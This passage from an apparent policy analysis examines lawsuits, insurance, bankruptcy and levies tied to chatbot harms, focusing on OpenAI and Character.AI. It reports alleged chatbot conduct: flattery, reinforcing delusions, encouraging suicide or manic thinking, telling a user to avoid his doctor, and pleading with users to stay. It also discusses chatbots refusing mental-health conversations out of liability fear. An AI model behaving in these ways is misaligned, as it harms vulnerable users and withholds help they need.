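The financial losses they claim are funeral costs and the support Adam would have given them as an adult. These sums are likely to be small for a 16-year-old, though a jury could add punitive damages if it found the company's conduct bad enough.

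More suits followed in November 2025. In one, described in McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of 23-year-old Zane Shamblin blame the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT for his mental illness and suicide. The lawyers in these cases asked a court to handle them together. A judge agreed on February 3, 2026, and combined 12 cases from four counties in what became Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431 (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026).

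Coordination lets one judge manage the exchange of evidence and rule once on questions that all the cases share. Unlike in a class action, each plaintiff must still prove what happened to them. OpenAI supported the request and the Raines opposed it. One likely reason for their opposition is delay, since they had already been in court for five months and the order halted all the cases until a new judge took over.

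The plaintiffs' lawyers describe a common set of design choices: a memory that stores intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, sycophancy, pressure to keep talking, and availability at any hour. They argue that these create dependence and can take the place of human relationships. Several of these features also make a chatbot useful. For example, a chatbot is a better tutor if it remembers which equations a student found hard. The plaintiffs will therefore have to persuade a jury that a safer version could have kept most of the benefit.

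The proceeding had grown to 33 lawsuits by December 1, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees it and in August approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, a question that was still open at the start of December.

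### What a plaintiff has to prove

Most of the private suits combine several legal theories, so that the case can continue if one of them fails. State governments rely more on claims of consumer deception.

| Theory | What the plaintiff must prove |
|---|---|
| Defective design | The chatbot is a product, its design was defective, and the defect caused the injury |
| Failure to warn | The provider knew or should have known of a danger and did not warn of it adequately, and a warning would have prevented the injury |
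| Negligence | The provider owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and this caused the injury |
| Consumer deception | The provider misled consumers; a state usually need not prove that any particular person was injured |

Lawyers call the design claim "strict liability", but it is less strict than what economists mean by the term. Under American product law, a provider is liable for harm caused by a design only if the design was defective. California courts consider a design defective if the product was less safe than ordinary consumers would expect, or if the design's risks outweighed its benefits. A provider that had installed every sensible safeguard could still harm some users without owing them compensation.

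California makes the second test easier for plaintiffs. Under *Barker v. Lull Engineering*, a 1978 decision of the state's supreme court, once a plaintiff shows that a product's design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. That rule would help chatbot plaintiffs a good deal, because the company knows which safer versions it tested and what they cost. The rule is probably one reason OpenAI wants the court to call ChatGPT a service rather than a product.

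A failure-to-warn claim depends on whether a warning would have changed what someone did. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers, and Conway found this enough for the claim to proceed. Goldman questions whether a mother who did not use the app would have seen the warning. Even a successful claim might change little, because a provider can add a one-sentence warning to its sign-up page at almost no cost and then argue, as cigarette makers did, that its customers accepted the risk.

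A negligence claim does not require the chatbot to be a product, so it would survive a ruling for OpenAI that its chatbot is not one. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway found a duty of care because Character Technologies had released an app that created a foreseeable risk and was in a position to control that risk. The plaintiff would then have to show what a careful provider would have done, such as alerting a parent or training the model to disagree.

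### Harm to people who never used the chatbot

Some plaintiffs had no control over the chatbot use at issue. In 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. A state court case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her death, and a separate federal case, brought for his estate, concerns whether it contributed to his. In April 2026 a federal judge refused to pause the federal case to wait for the state case, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). OpenAI may be able to argue that Soelberg was partly to blame for his own death, a defense it could hardly use against Adams.

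A woman has also sued OpenAI, alleging that her former boyfriend used ChatGPT while stalking her. Her complaint, Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026), includes a claim of negligent entrustment, which courts usually apply to people who lend a car or a gun to someone they know to be dangerous. OpenAI suspended the man's account the day before she sued. Within days, a judge ordered the company to keep the account blocked and to give her lawyers his chat logs, as Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* reports. Courts can therefore use liability law to stop a continuing danger as well as to compensate for past harm.

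The largest group of such cases concerns a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, which killed eight people and wounded 27. OpenAI had closed the attacker's account eight months earlier without telling the police. Victims' families filed seven suits in April, and survivors filed 30 more around the start of September, according to The New York Times (2026). The provincial government announced in July that it had hired lawyers in British Columbia and California to sue OpenAI. Lee (2026) writes in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the province's legal theory is new and that its suit faces real obstacles.

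These plaintiffs want providers to have a duty to warn. California has required therapists since 1976 to take reasonable steps to protect people whom their patients threaten, but a therapist knows each patient. Suppose 100 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users are planning an attack, and a monitoring system detects 90 of them but wrongly flags one in 100,000 of the others. Reporting everyone flagged would send the police to about 130 harmless people for every dangerous one. The Tumbler Ridge claim is narrower, since OpenAI had already found the account worrying enough to close. A duty limited to accounts that staff had examined and closed over threats of violence would produce far fewer false reports.

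In a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). In the Tumbler Ridge cases, it has asked a California court to send the plaintiffs to Canada. It argues that the police, doctors, school officials and much of the evidence about causes are there, beyond the court's reach (MLex, *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*, 2026).

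### State suits over misleading claims

Florida sued OpenAI and its CEO, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The state alleges product liability, negligence and deceptive trade practices, and seeks civil penalties and limits on collecting data from children under 13, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Sues OpenAI, Sam Altman Over Chatbot Safety Concerns* (2026). The Florida Attorney General also wants Altman to pay personally for harm to Floridians. Personal liability could influence an executive even if his company can easily afford the penalties.

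Eight more states sued OpenAI on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states wrote their complaints with the same lawyers but filed them separately, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in them. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. They cite the app's age ratings of 12+ and 13+, its sycophancy and imitation of emotion, and OpenAI's unfulfilled promise to devote more computing power to safety research.

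Suing for deception is attractive because a state has to show that the company made a misleading claim, not what made each person ill. A court can then impose a penalty for each violation. New Mexico won $375 million from Meta this way. If a state had 200,000 ChatGPT users and a court fined OpenAI $5,000 for misleading each of them, the total would be $1 billion, however many of them the chatbot had made ill.

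Such a penalty is a poor substitute for a charge on harm. The money goes to the state, which need not spend it on the people affected. A provider can also avoid future penalties by promising less instead of making its chatbot safer. If OpenAI told parents that ChatGPT sometimes reinforces delusions, it would no longer be misleading them on that point, but ChatGPT would still reinforce delusions. More honest claims would still help, because parents who knew the risk could choose a safer product.

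The nine states can learn from one another's evidence, but OpenAI could win in some courts and lose in others on almost the same facts. Bernard and Hendrix note that the states' claims resemble those Meta settled in August, which suggests that the states may be aiming for a similar agreement.

### Prior illness, terms of use and other defenses

OpenAI denies responsibility for Adam Raine's death. It says he had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, looked for information elsewhere, and told people close to him, who he said ignored him. It also says that ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis services or people he trusted, and that he got around its safeguards by pretending to be writing a character.

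In most American courts, an earlier illness does not by itself defeat a claim. A defendant who makes a vulnerable person worse has to pay for the additional harm. For example, if a man with bipolar disorder missed six months of work after a chatbot worsened his illness, but would have missed two anyway, the provider would owe him for the other four. *Lawsuit says ChatGPT encouraged disabled man's suicide attempt* (Carroll, 2026) reports such a claim by a man with bipolar disorder who says ChatGPT encouraged his manic thinking. The clinical evidence of harm is strongest for people who are already ill.

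Evidence about the individual patient can also save a claim that would fail on statistics alone. Suppose that chatbots cause 10% of psychotic episodes among heavy users, so the odds are nine to one against a chatbot having caused any one patient's episode. Suppose also that one patient's chat log shows the chatbot telling him to avoid his doctor. If such logs are 20 times as common among patients whose episodes were caused by a chatbot as among the others, the odds become 20 to nine in his favor, a probability of 69%. Any ratio above nine would meet the more-likely-than-not test. Nobody has measured the real ratio, so experts for each side will probably argue about it.

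Suicide cases face a further difficulty because American courts have often treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between someone else's carelessness and the death. Families can best answer this by showing that the provider could foresee the suicide and had taken on a role close to that of a confidant. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning in a given week, which makes it hard to argue that later deaths were unforeseeable.

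The same figure weakens OpenAI's argument that Adam broke its terms of use, which forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. A company that knows more than a million people a week will break a rule cannot rely on that rule as its main safeguard. Terms of use may protect the provider better when an adult disguised his purpose, because the chatbot had less chance to recognize the danger.

Section 230 covers what users post, such as a stranger's cruel message on Instagram. It is less likely to protect chatbot providers, because their own models compose the messages. A provider might still argue that a reply only rearranges what the user and other people have written, but the companies in *Garcia* relied on free speech instead.

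### Moving the burden of proof

Plaintiffs would win more often if the law made the provider prove that its chatbot had not caused the harm. This would be reasonable where the provider holds the evidence, as it does with chat logs and safety tests. But if the chatbot had caused only one in ten of the breakdowns that led to lawsuits, and the logs were ambiguous, the provider would lose every case and pay for nine breakdowns it did not cause for each one it did. It might then stop its chatbot from having conversations that do more good than harm.

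A legislature could limit this risk by shifting the burden of proof only if a provider deleted the logs, refused to hand them over or skipped required safety tests. This would help individual families and encourage providers to keep the records that researchers need to estimate the attributable share. But it would also require providers to keep intimate conversations for years, and some users would reasonably object to that.

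### Whether liability would make chatbots refuse to help

A provider worried about lawsuits could have its chatbot reply to any mention of suicide with a telephone number and end the conversation. Some plaintiffs' claims give providers a reason to do this. The Raines object that OpenAI removed a safeguard that ended such conversations. The family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026, alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services.

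A chatbot that refuses to discuss a user's mental health could do harm that never reaches court. In the American survey that Kahlon and colleagues describe, most young people who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody. For some of them, a refusal might end the only conversation they were having about it. If such a person later died, the log would contain no harmful reply, and the family would have little basis for a lawsuit.

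An invented example shows how this distorts a provider's choice. Suppose 100,000 people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts in a year, and 50 of them would die if it refused to talk. The current model prevents 15 of those deaths but causes five other deaths. A more careful model also prevents 15 but causes only one death. The provider pays $5 million for each death its chatbot causes.

| Choice | Deaths in total | Deaths the chatbot causes | Damages under strict liability |
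|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to talk | 50 | 0 | $0 |
| Current model | 40 | 5 | $25 million |
| More careful model | 36 | 1 | $5 million |

The careful model is best for users, but under strict liability the provider's cheapest option is refusal, because the provider pays for deaths its chatbot causes and receives nothing for deaths it prevents. Without any liability, the provider has no financial reason to replace the current model. In this example, a negligence rule works better than either. If courts judge care correctly, a provider that uses the careful model owes nothing, so it keeps its users and gains nothing by refusing.

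Courts will sometimes judge wrongly, however. Thirty-six families could still sue over a death that followed a conversation with the careful model, and most could not tell whether the chatbot had helped or harmed the person who died. If courts wrongly ruled for a third of them, the provider would owe $60 million and would again find refusal attractive.

A safe harbor, which protects a provider from certain lawsuits if it meets a published standard, could solve this problem. The standard might require a model to pass independent tests on conversations about suicide. In the example, the safe harbor would remove the $60 million risk. The tests would have to count a refusal as a failure, or providers could qualify by having their models refuse all such conversations.

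Safe harbors have their own drawbacks. The family of the one person whom the careful model harmed would get nothing unless a levy or another fund paid them. A protected provider would also have little reason to adopt safeguards that the standard did not yet require, and chatbots change much faster than official standards. Lawmakers could reduce both problems by letting the protection expire after a year or two and withholding it from providers that ignored a danger they knew about.

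The objection also applies to some claims much more than others. A provider does not have to make its chatbot refuse any topic to stop it from flattering users, claiming to be a real person or pleading with users to stay. General assistants handled most adolescents' emergencies appropriately in the study that JCOTS describes, so refusal is not the only safe option. Courts would do less damage if they held providers liable for features like flattery and pleading, and were more cautious about blaming them for a single badly judged reply.

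After the Raines sued, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would offer crisis resources more readily and let parents monitor their children's use. Neither change makes ChatGPT refuse to talk to users. The announcement shows that a lawsuit can influence a provider before any court orders it to pay, though bad publicity may have mattered more than the prospect of damages.

### Harms that do not reach court

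Most private plaintiffs are suing over a death, a breakdown or an act of violence that they or a family member suffered. The milder harms on JCOTS's list appear mainly as background to these events.

| Alleged harm | Examples of cases | Who sues |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide | *Garcia*, *Raine*, *Shamblin*, *Habib* | Parents |
| A breakdown or suicide attempt that the user survived | Several of the coordinated cases | The user |
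| Violence or stalking | Adams, Tumbler Ridge, Florida State University, *Jane Doe* | Victims and their families |
| Misleading claims about safety | Florida and eight other states | State governments |
| Loneliness, lost sleep, time and friendships | Usually only as part of a more serious claim | Hardly anyone |

A few cases test whether providers can be held liable for less severe harm. Paul Hebert, who runs an organization for people recovering from dependence on AI, sued OpenAI in May 2026 over several months of psychological harm. Tech Observer (2026) contrasts his suit with the psychosis claims that make up much of the coordinated proceeding. If Hebert wins, other people who became ill but recovered may sue. However, he says his harm was documented, and most people who struggle for a few months do not collect evidence.

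Many families never learn that there was anything to sue over. A family that never opens a dead son's account will probably attribute his death to depression alone. Mathias Habib's parents had no worries about ChatGPT before he died. They waited three months for information while Lebanese investigators examined his devices, and then had to find American lawyers.

The lawsuits may represent only a small fraction of the harm chatbots have caused. OpenAI's figures imply about 560,000 cases of apparent psychosis or mania among users in one week in 2025. If chatbots had caused only 1% of them, or 5,600, the 33 coordinated suits would equal 0.6% of that number, and some of those suits concern suicide instead. If all 33 plaintiffs won $6 million each, as Kaley did against Meta and Google, the total of $198 million would be less than 20 cents per weekly ChatGPT user.

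Small losses are even harder to recover by suing. A lawyer who takes a third of the award could earn $2 million from a case like Kaley's, but less than $17 from a user who lost $50 worth of sleep. Such claims are also hard to combine in a class action, because lost sleep and neglected friendships differ from one user to the next. A mother and her two children brought a proposed class action against OpenAI on October 13, but it concerns the company's acquisition of children's data, about which every child in such a class can make much the same complaint.

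Most public costs also remain with public services. Unlike the states that sued tobacco companies over medical costs, the eight states that sued OpenAI in October mainly accuse it of misleading consumers and misusing children's data. Even if they win, the hospitals and schools that look after distressed users may receive nothing.

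## Insurance and the provider that cannot pay

On October 12, 2026, Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court oversees its reorganization or sale. It also pauses most lawsuits against the company, so a family with a claim has to wait with its other creditors.

### Why Character.AI failed

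Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that 404 Media took from a declaration by the chief executive, Colin Adams. The two cost figures below are averages for January to August 2026.

| Item | Millions of dollars a month |
|---|---|
| Revenue from all sources, at its peak | 5.3 |
| Computing | 7.0 |
| Salaries and benefits | 2.5 |
| Loss, as of August 2026 | 8 to 9 |

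Computing alone cost more than Character.AI earned in its best month, so the company would have lost money even if nobody had sued it. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) notes that these costs rise with every conversation. A free user who talked for four hours a night therefore lost the company money unless the advertising he saw covered the cost.

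Character.AI also blamed "potential litigation related liabilities" and its dealings with regulators. The lawsuits probably did the most damage by deterring buyers and investors. Koebler (2026) argues in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* that other AI companies have similar costs but can raise new money or use profits from advertising. Character.AI's bankers approached about 28 possible buyers and investors and received one proposal, which proved unworkable. One banker said in a court declaration that those approached had found the "litigation and regulatory overhang" too great, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*. But the company was losing about $100 million a year and would have struggled to find a buyer anyway.

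### What injured families can collect

At an auction in December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition bid more than $32 million for the Character.ai app, brand and AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Of this, $24.7 million is cash. Disney is paying $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims, but it had already paid $7.5 million before the bankruptcy. Character Technologies has more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

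In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders collect first, from the assets that secure their loans. The lawyers and bankers who run the bankruptcy come next, followed by certain wages and taxes. Injured people usually rank below all of these, as unsecured creditors alongside ordinary suppliers. In a liquidation, punitive damages rank lower still.

Suppose an insolvent provider has $30 million left for unsecured creditors. It owes suppliers $50 million, and 20 families have claims worth $5 million each. The claims total $150 million, so everyone receives 20 cents on the dollar and each family gets $1 million. If the provider had $100 million of insurance that covered the families' claims, each family would receive the full $5 million and the suppliers would receive 60 cents on the dollar.

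Bankruptcy does not cancel a liability policy, so victims can usually still collect from the insurer up to the policy's limit. They can also usually sue other companies that share responsibility. In its 2024 ruling on the opioid maker Purdue Pharma, the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan cannot release such companies from claims without the victims' consent. If Character.AI went bankrupt, a family with a new claim over its chatbots could therefore still sue Google, but would have to show that Google was itself responsible.

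The terms of the January settlements with five families are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much Google or any insurer contributed. If Character.AI had not fully paid a family's settlement by October, that family would be an unsecured creditor for the rest.

Google paid about $2.7 billion in 2024 to license Character.AI's technology and rehire its founders, according to The Wall Street Journal, and much of that money went to Character.AI's shareholders. A rule requiring the company to keep some of it for injured users would have left the company much more to pay them with two years later.

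### What passes to the buyer

Character Technologies asked the court to approve a sale "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). The contract the buyer signed in November, before the auction, requires a court order freeing the buyer from liability for users' conversations before the sale closes. The buyer would be responsible for harm its chatbot does afterwards. If a man became dependent on a character in 2025 and had a breakdown in 2027, his lawyers would have to separate the new owner's contribution to the breakdown from the old owner's.

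The same contract does not commit the buyer to any safety or privacy rules after the sale closes (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, 2026). State attorneys general had asked for such rules in October. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) lists their conditions, which include reliable age checks, limits on minors' open-ended chats, crisis safeguards, and the removal of characters that pose as therapists or doctors. Character.AI had already barred users it knew to be under 18 from open-ended chats, but the states noted that this was voluntary and a buyer could reverse it.

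Character.AI says the buyer will uphold its safety standards and no under-18 accounts will transfer. The states think the company probably classified many minors as adults between 2022 and 2025, in which case some children's accounts would transfer too. The court planned to consider the sale on December 7 and 8 and could still attach conditions.

The buyer may also be unable to pay large claims. It was formed on November 13, the day before Character.AI selected it as an opening bidder, and its owner is a fund managed by Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that Character.AI tried to keep Octave's name secret until the judge required the company to disclose it. If the buyer has few assets besides the app, a family that wins a case over a future death could find that the buyer is bankrupt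 too.

### What insurers have done

Many companies carry general liability insurance, which pays for injuries to the public and for defending lawsuits. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI, the type of AI that produces text or images. One version removes cover for bodily injury arising from generative AI. A chatbot provider whose insurer adds this exclusion loses most of the cover it would want.

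The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from their policies, although AIG said it had no plans at the time to use the exclusions. Berkley's wording could exclude almost any claim involving AI from several types of business policy.

Even without an AI exclusion, a provider's insurance may not cover psychological harm. General liability insurance covers "bodily injury", a term that many American courts do not extend to distress without physical symptoms. Technology companies often buy separate cover for faulty services, but those policies commonly exclude bodily injury. A suicide might therefore be covered only by the general liability policy, and a year of loneliness might not be covered at all.

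Large providers have trouble buying enough cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources put the amount much lower. OpenAI was also considering self-insurance, setting aside its own money for claims. $300 million would come to about $9 million for each of the 33 coordinated California cases, but it is less than 2% of what Meta agreed to pay over social media.

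Other insurers sell policies designed for AI. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering cover through Lloyd's of London for losses caused by AI systems that perform worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits. These products mainly serve businesses worried about mistakes by the AI they use. An insurer can learn little from an error rate about whether a chatbot makes its users dependent, because a chatbot can answer every question correctly and still discourage a user from seeing friends.

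### Whether deliberate design can cause an accident

General liability policies usually cover an injury only if an accident caused it. In California, a deliberate act is generally not an accident, even if the policyholder did not intend the injury. Insurers there must defend a policyholder if any part of a lawsuit might be covered, but in *Travelers v. Actavis* (2017) a state appeal court held that insurers did not have to defend drug makers sued over opioids, because the lawsuits concerned deliberate marketing and its foreseeable results.

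Meta's insurers made a similar argument in Delaware about lawsuits over social media addiction, and a trial court agreed that they had no duty to defend the company. The plaintiffs had alleged negligence as well as deliberate wrongdoing, but the alleged negligence still consisted of design decisions that Meta had made on purpose. Meta can afford its own lawyers, but the maker of a small companion app could go out of business before any trial if its insurer didn't provide lawyers.

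By the same reasoning, insurers could refuse to cover many chatbot claims. A provider acts deliberately when it programs a character to plead with departing users or chooses a memory feature to keep people talking. It is less clear whether sycophancy is deliberate. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update within days because it had made the model excessively flattering, which the company said it had not intended. A provider could argue that such a change was an accident, but its insurer would reply that the provider deliberately trained the model on users' approval and that flattery was a foreseeable result.

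Proof that executives knowingly designed an addictive product can persuade a jury to award punitive damages, but it can also remove the insurance coverage that would have paid the family. California forbids insurance for willful harm and for punitive damages. A family suing OpenAI might accept that risk because the company has its own money, but a family suing a small provider might recover more by claiming only negligence.

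### How compulsory cover would work

A law could require any provider above a certain size to hold an insurance policy before offering its chatbot to the public. The law would have to override the exclusions, since otherwise providers could comply by buying policies that paid for nothing. It could also let victims collect from the insurer even if the provider had acted deliberately, and let the insurer recover the money from the provider. Some countries' car insurance laws work this way, so an injured pedestrian can still be compensated if the driver hit him deliberately.

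The European Parliament proposed compulsory insurance for high-risk AI in October 2020. Operators would have been strictly liable, and required to insure themselves, for up to €2 million for death or injury and up to €1 million for property damage and for serious non-physical harm that caused a measurable financial loss. The European Commission left the insurance requirement out of the AI liability law it proposed in 2022 and abandoned in 2025. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots lets injured users sue but does not require providers to insure against those claims.

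The minimum coverage matters as much as the requirement to carry insurance, because if it is too low, a provider with few assets still cannot pay damages above it. Governments also tend not to update minimums. California's minimum for car insurance, for example, stayed at $15,000 per injured person from 1967 until 2025. A minimum for chatbots could rise automatically with inflation and with the number of users, since 20 million users can suffer many more serious injuries in a year than 20,000.

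Private insurers would probably set premiums, and a regulator would check that the insurers could pay claims and did not overcharge. Insurers would want to know how the chatbot responds to suicidal or delusional users, how well it identifies children, how long the provider keeps logs, and how the provider tests a new model before release. They could test much of this themselves, and could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' test of farewell tactics after every update.

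Insurance premiums, like the threat of lawsuits, could push a provider to refuse difficult conversations, unless a regulator required insurers to score unhelpful refusals as failures.

Premiums could put some providers out of business. Character.AI's peak revenue was $5.3 million a month, or about $3.20 a year for each of its 20 million monthly users. The invented provider in the economic examples needed $15 a user for its safeguard and insurance together. With costs like that, Character.AI would have had to raise far more from its users or close, and closing would have taken the service away from many people who used it without apparent harm.

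### Whether insurers reduce harm

The best evidence that insurance can make companies safer comes from underground fuel tanks. American tank owners have to show that they can pay to clean up leaks, and many states created public funds to help them, charging everyone similar fees. Michigan ended its fund's cover in the 1990s, so owners had to buy private insurance, which cost more for old and badly protected tanks. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) found that this change reduced leaks by more than 20%, preventing over 3,000 in eight years.

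The evidence from car insurance is less encouraging. In *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, Cohen and Dehejia (2004) compared American states as they introduced compulsory insurance. The laws reduced the number of uninsured drivers, which helped victims get compensation, but traffic deaths rose as more drivers became insured. This suggests that people took less care once an insurer would pay.

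The difference is probably that insurers can easily check a tank's age and construction, whereas in the 1990s they could hardly tell whether a driver was looking at the road. A chatbot resembles a tank in that an insurer can cheaply run thousands of test conversations. But a provider may learn to pass those tests without reducing the harm to users, which is harder to see than a leak in a tank.

Insurers also need a commercial reason to reduce risk. Abraham and Schwarcz (2022), in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, argue that insurers often do much less to reduce it than many legal scholars believe. An insurer that pays for research on safer chatbots cannot easily stop its rivals from using the results. Raising every provider's premium may be simpler, but that spreads the cost of harm without reducing the harm.

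### Whether psychological harm is insurable

Claims can be made many years after the harm. In California, a child injured at 13 can generally sue until the age of 20, so a claim over a conversation in 2026 might not be made until 2033. Some policies cover injuries that happen during the policy year, however late the claim, while others cover only claims made during that year. The second type is easier to price, but it would not help a family claiming in 2033 if the provider had gone bankrupt in 2028 and stopped paying premiums. A compulsory scheme would have to require the first type, or make providers pay in advance for several years of cover after they close.

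Insurers also have little loss history to base prices on. No chatbot lawsuit appears to have reached a verdict, and the harm would be ten times larger if the attributable share were 10% instead of 1%. An insurer that feared the higher figure would charge for it, and careful providers would pay too much. Insurers handled similar ignorance about cyberattacks by starting with low coverage limits and adjusting prices as claims came in. They could do the same for chatbots, but this would leave the largest claims uninsured in the early years.

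Model updates are a harder problem, because one change affects every user at once. In the earlier example, the provider has 10 million users, and each year one in 10,000 suffers $200,000 of harm. If the injuries are independent, the total varies little from year to year. In 19 years out of 20, the provider will have between about 940 and 1,060 victims, costing $188 million to $212 million. But if a bad update doubles the risk, it will have about 2,000 victims, costing about $400 million.

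Insurers normally protect themselves by covering many customers who are unlikely to make large claims in the same year. That works poorly if 50 companion apps all run on the same model, because one change to the model could lead to claims against all of them. An insurer could limit its total payments for any one model, or charge less to providers that release updates to a small group of users first. The government could also pay part of the largest losses, as the United States agreed to do for terrorism when insurers withdrew cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

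Insurers can still cover serious injuries despite these difficulties, as long as the sums are capped. Insurance does little for diffuse harm, because an insurer pays nothing to someone who loses sleep but never sues.

### Bonds, industry pools and parent companies

A bond avoids the problem of pricing the risk. The provider deposits a fixed sum, or pays a financial company to guarantee it, and injured people are paid from that sum before any other creditors. If the 20 families in the earlier example had a $40 million bond to draw on first, and $30 million was still left in the bankruptcy, each would receive about $2.8 million instead of $1 million. The provider also has a reason to be careful, because it gets the deposit back if nobody has a valid claim. But a start-up with a useful product may not have $40 million to lock away. A legislature could require the deposit to grow as the provider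 gains users or pays out money to shareholders.

The American nuclear industry combines insurance with a shared pool. Each plant carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Each owner therefore has a strong interest in how carefully the others operate, and after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 the industry set up its own organization to inspect plants.

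A pool funded by chatbot providers could pay victims when an app's provider goes bankrupt, but OpenAI and Google would probably contribute most of the money. They might then press for strict inspections of small rivals, and some of those inspections would keep competitors out without making chatbots safer. Basing contributions on risk would help, though the pool would have as little data as a private insurer. Mutual inspection would also be much harder than in the American nuclear industry, which has fewer than 100 reactors, because there could be thousands of chatbot apps.

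Making owners and suppliers liable would reach companies that already have money. But under American law, a parent company is not normally liable for its subsidiary's wrongs merely because it owns the subsidiary. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), though a parent can be liable for its own acts or for misusing the subsidiary to evade responsibility. To hold Octave's fund liable, a family injured by Character.AI under its new owner would therefore have to show more than ownership.

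A legislature could change that rule for chatbots by making any owner with a controlling stake pay the damages that a provider cannot. Investors would then examine a companion app's safety before buying it, much as they already examine its debts. But some would refuse to fund any small provider, even a careful one. A narrower rule would exempt owners if the provider carried the required insurance or bond. Octave's fund could then choose between making sure Character.AI was properly insured and being liable for the damages it could not pay.

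## A levy on chatbot providers to fund care

No government appears to charge chatbot providers to fund mental health care. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on targets ranging from data centers to robots, but no mental health levy. American chatbot bills that involve money mostly rely on fines and private lawsuits, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Common Chatbot Provisions* (2026).

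The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3384* (2026), a bill filed in February, is the nearest thing to a chatbot levy. The bill would require companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts. Any fees, fines and penalties collected under the act would go to the state's fund for 988, the American crisis line, and the state could not move the money to other uses. But fines depend on violations, so the act might raise almost nothing if every provider complied.

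The same is true of the Addictive Design Act, which Representative Becca Balint of Vermont introduced in Congress in July. It would fine companies up to $5,000 for each minor affected by features such as avatars and typing bubbles, according to IANS's *US Bill Targets Addictive AI Chatbots for Minors* (2026).

### Social media charges in Chicago and Illinois

Since January 1, 2026, Chicago has charged social media companies 50 cents a month for each local user above 100,000 whose data they collect. The ordinance reserves the money for a fund that supports the city's mental and behavioral health services. In June the city raised its revenue forecast for the year from $31 million to $49.2 million, according to The Center Square's *Social media platforms challenge Chicago tax; Pritzker confident in statewide plan* (2026). At $6 per user per year, that implies about 8 million taxed users, which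 is more than the city's 2.7 million people because one resident may be counted on several platforms.

The city has not yet spent any of the money. Mayor Brandon Johnson's latest budget would be the first to do so, using $66.2 million, according to the local broadcaster WTTW News (2026).

The lawsuit comes from NetChoice, a technology industry group. NetChoice's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment and Injunctive Relief* (2026) makes four arguments:

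- The federal Internet Tax Freedom Act forbids state and local taxes on online services unless similar offline services pay them too.
- The Illinois constitution does not let a city tax an occupation without the legislature's permission.
- The First Amendment forbids taxes that single out particular media.
- The tax would burden interstate commerce, because a company could owe several places tax on the same activity.

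The first argument would be a serious problem for a state levy on chatbots. One of the act's sponsors said in 1998 that it would protect online services with no offline equivalent, and a chatbot may well be one. In 2013 the Illinois Supreme Court used the act to strike down a state tax law aimed at internet advertising. The act does not cover fees paid for a specific benefit, but providers would get little in return for paying into a fund that treats users.

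A federal levy would avoid the first two objections and probably the fourth. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass major tax bills with a simple majority, but most other bills may need a supermajority in the Senate. The free-speech objection would remain, though it would be weaker against a tax on all AI services than against one on companion chatbots alone.

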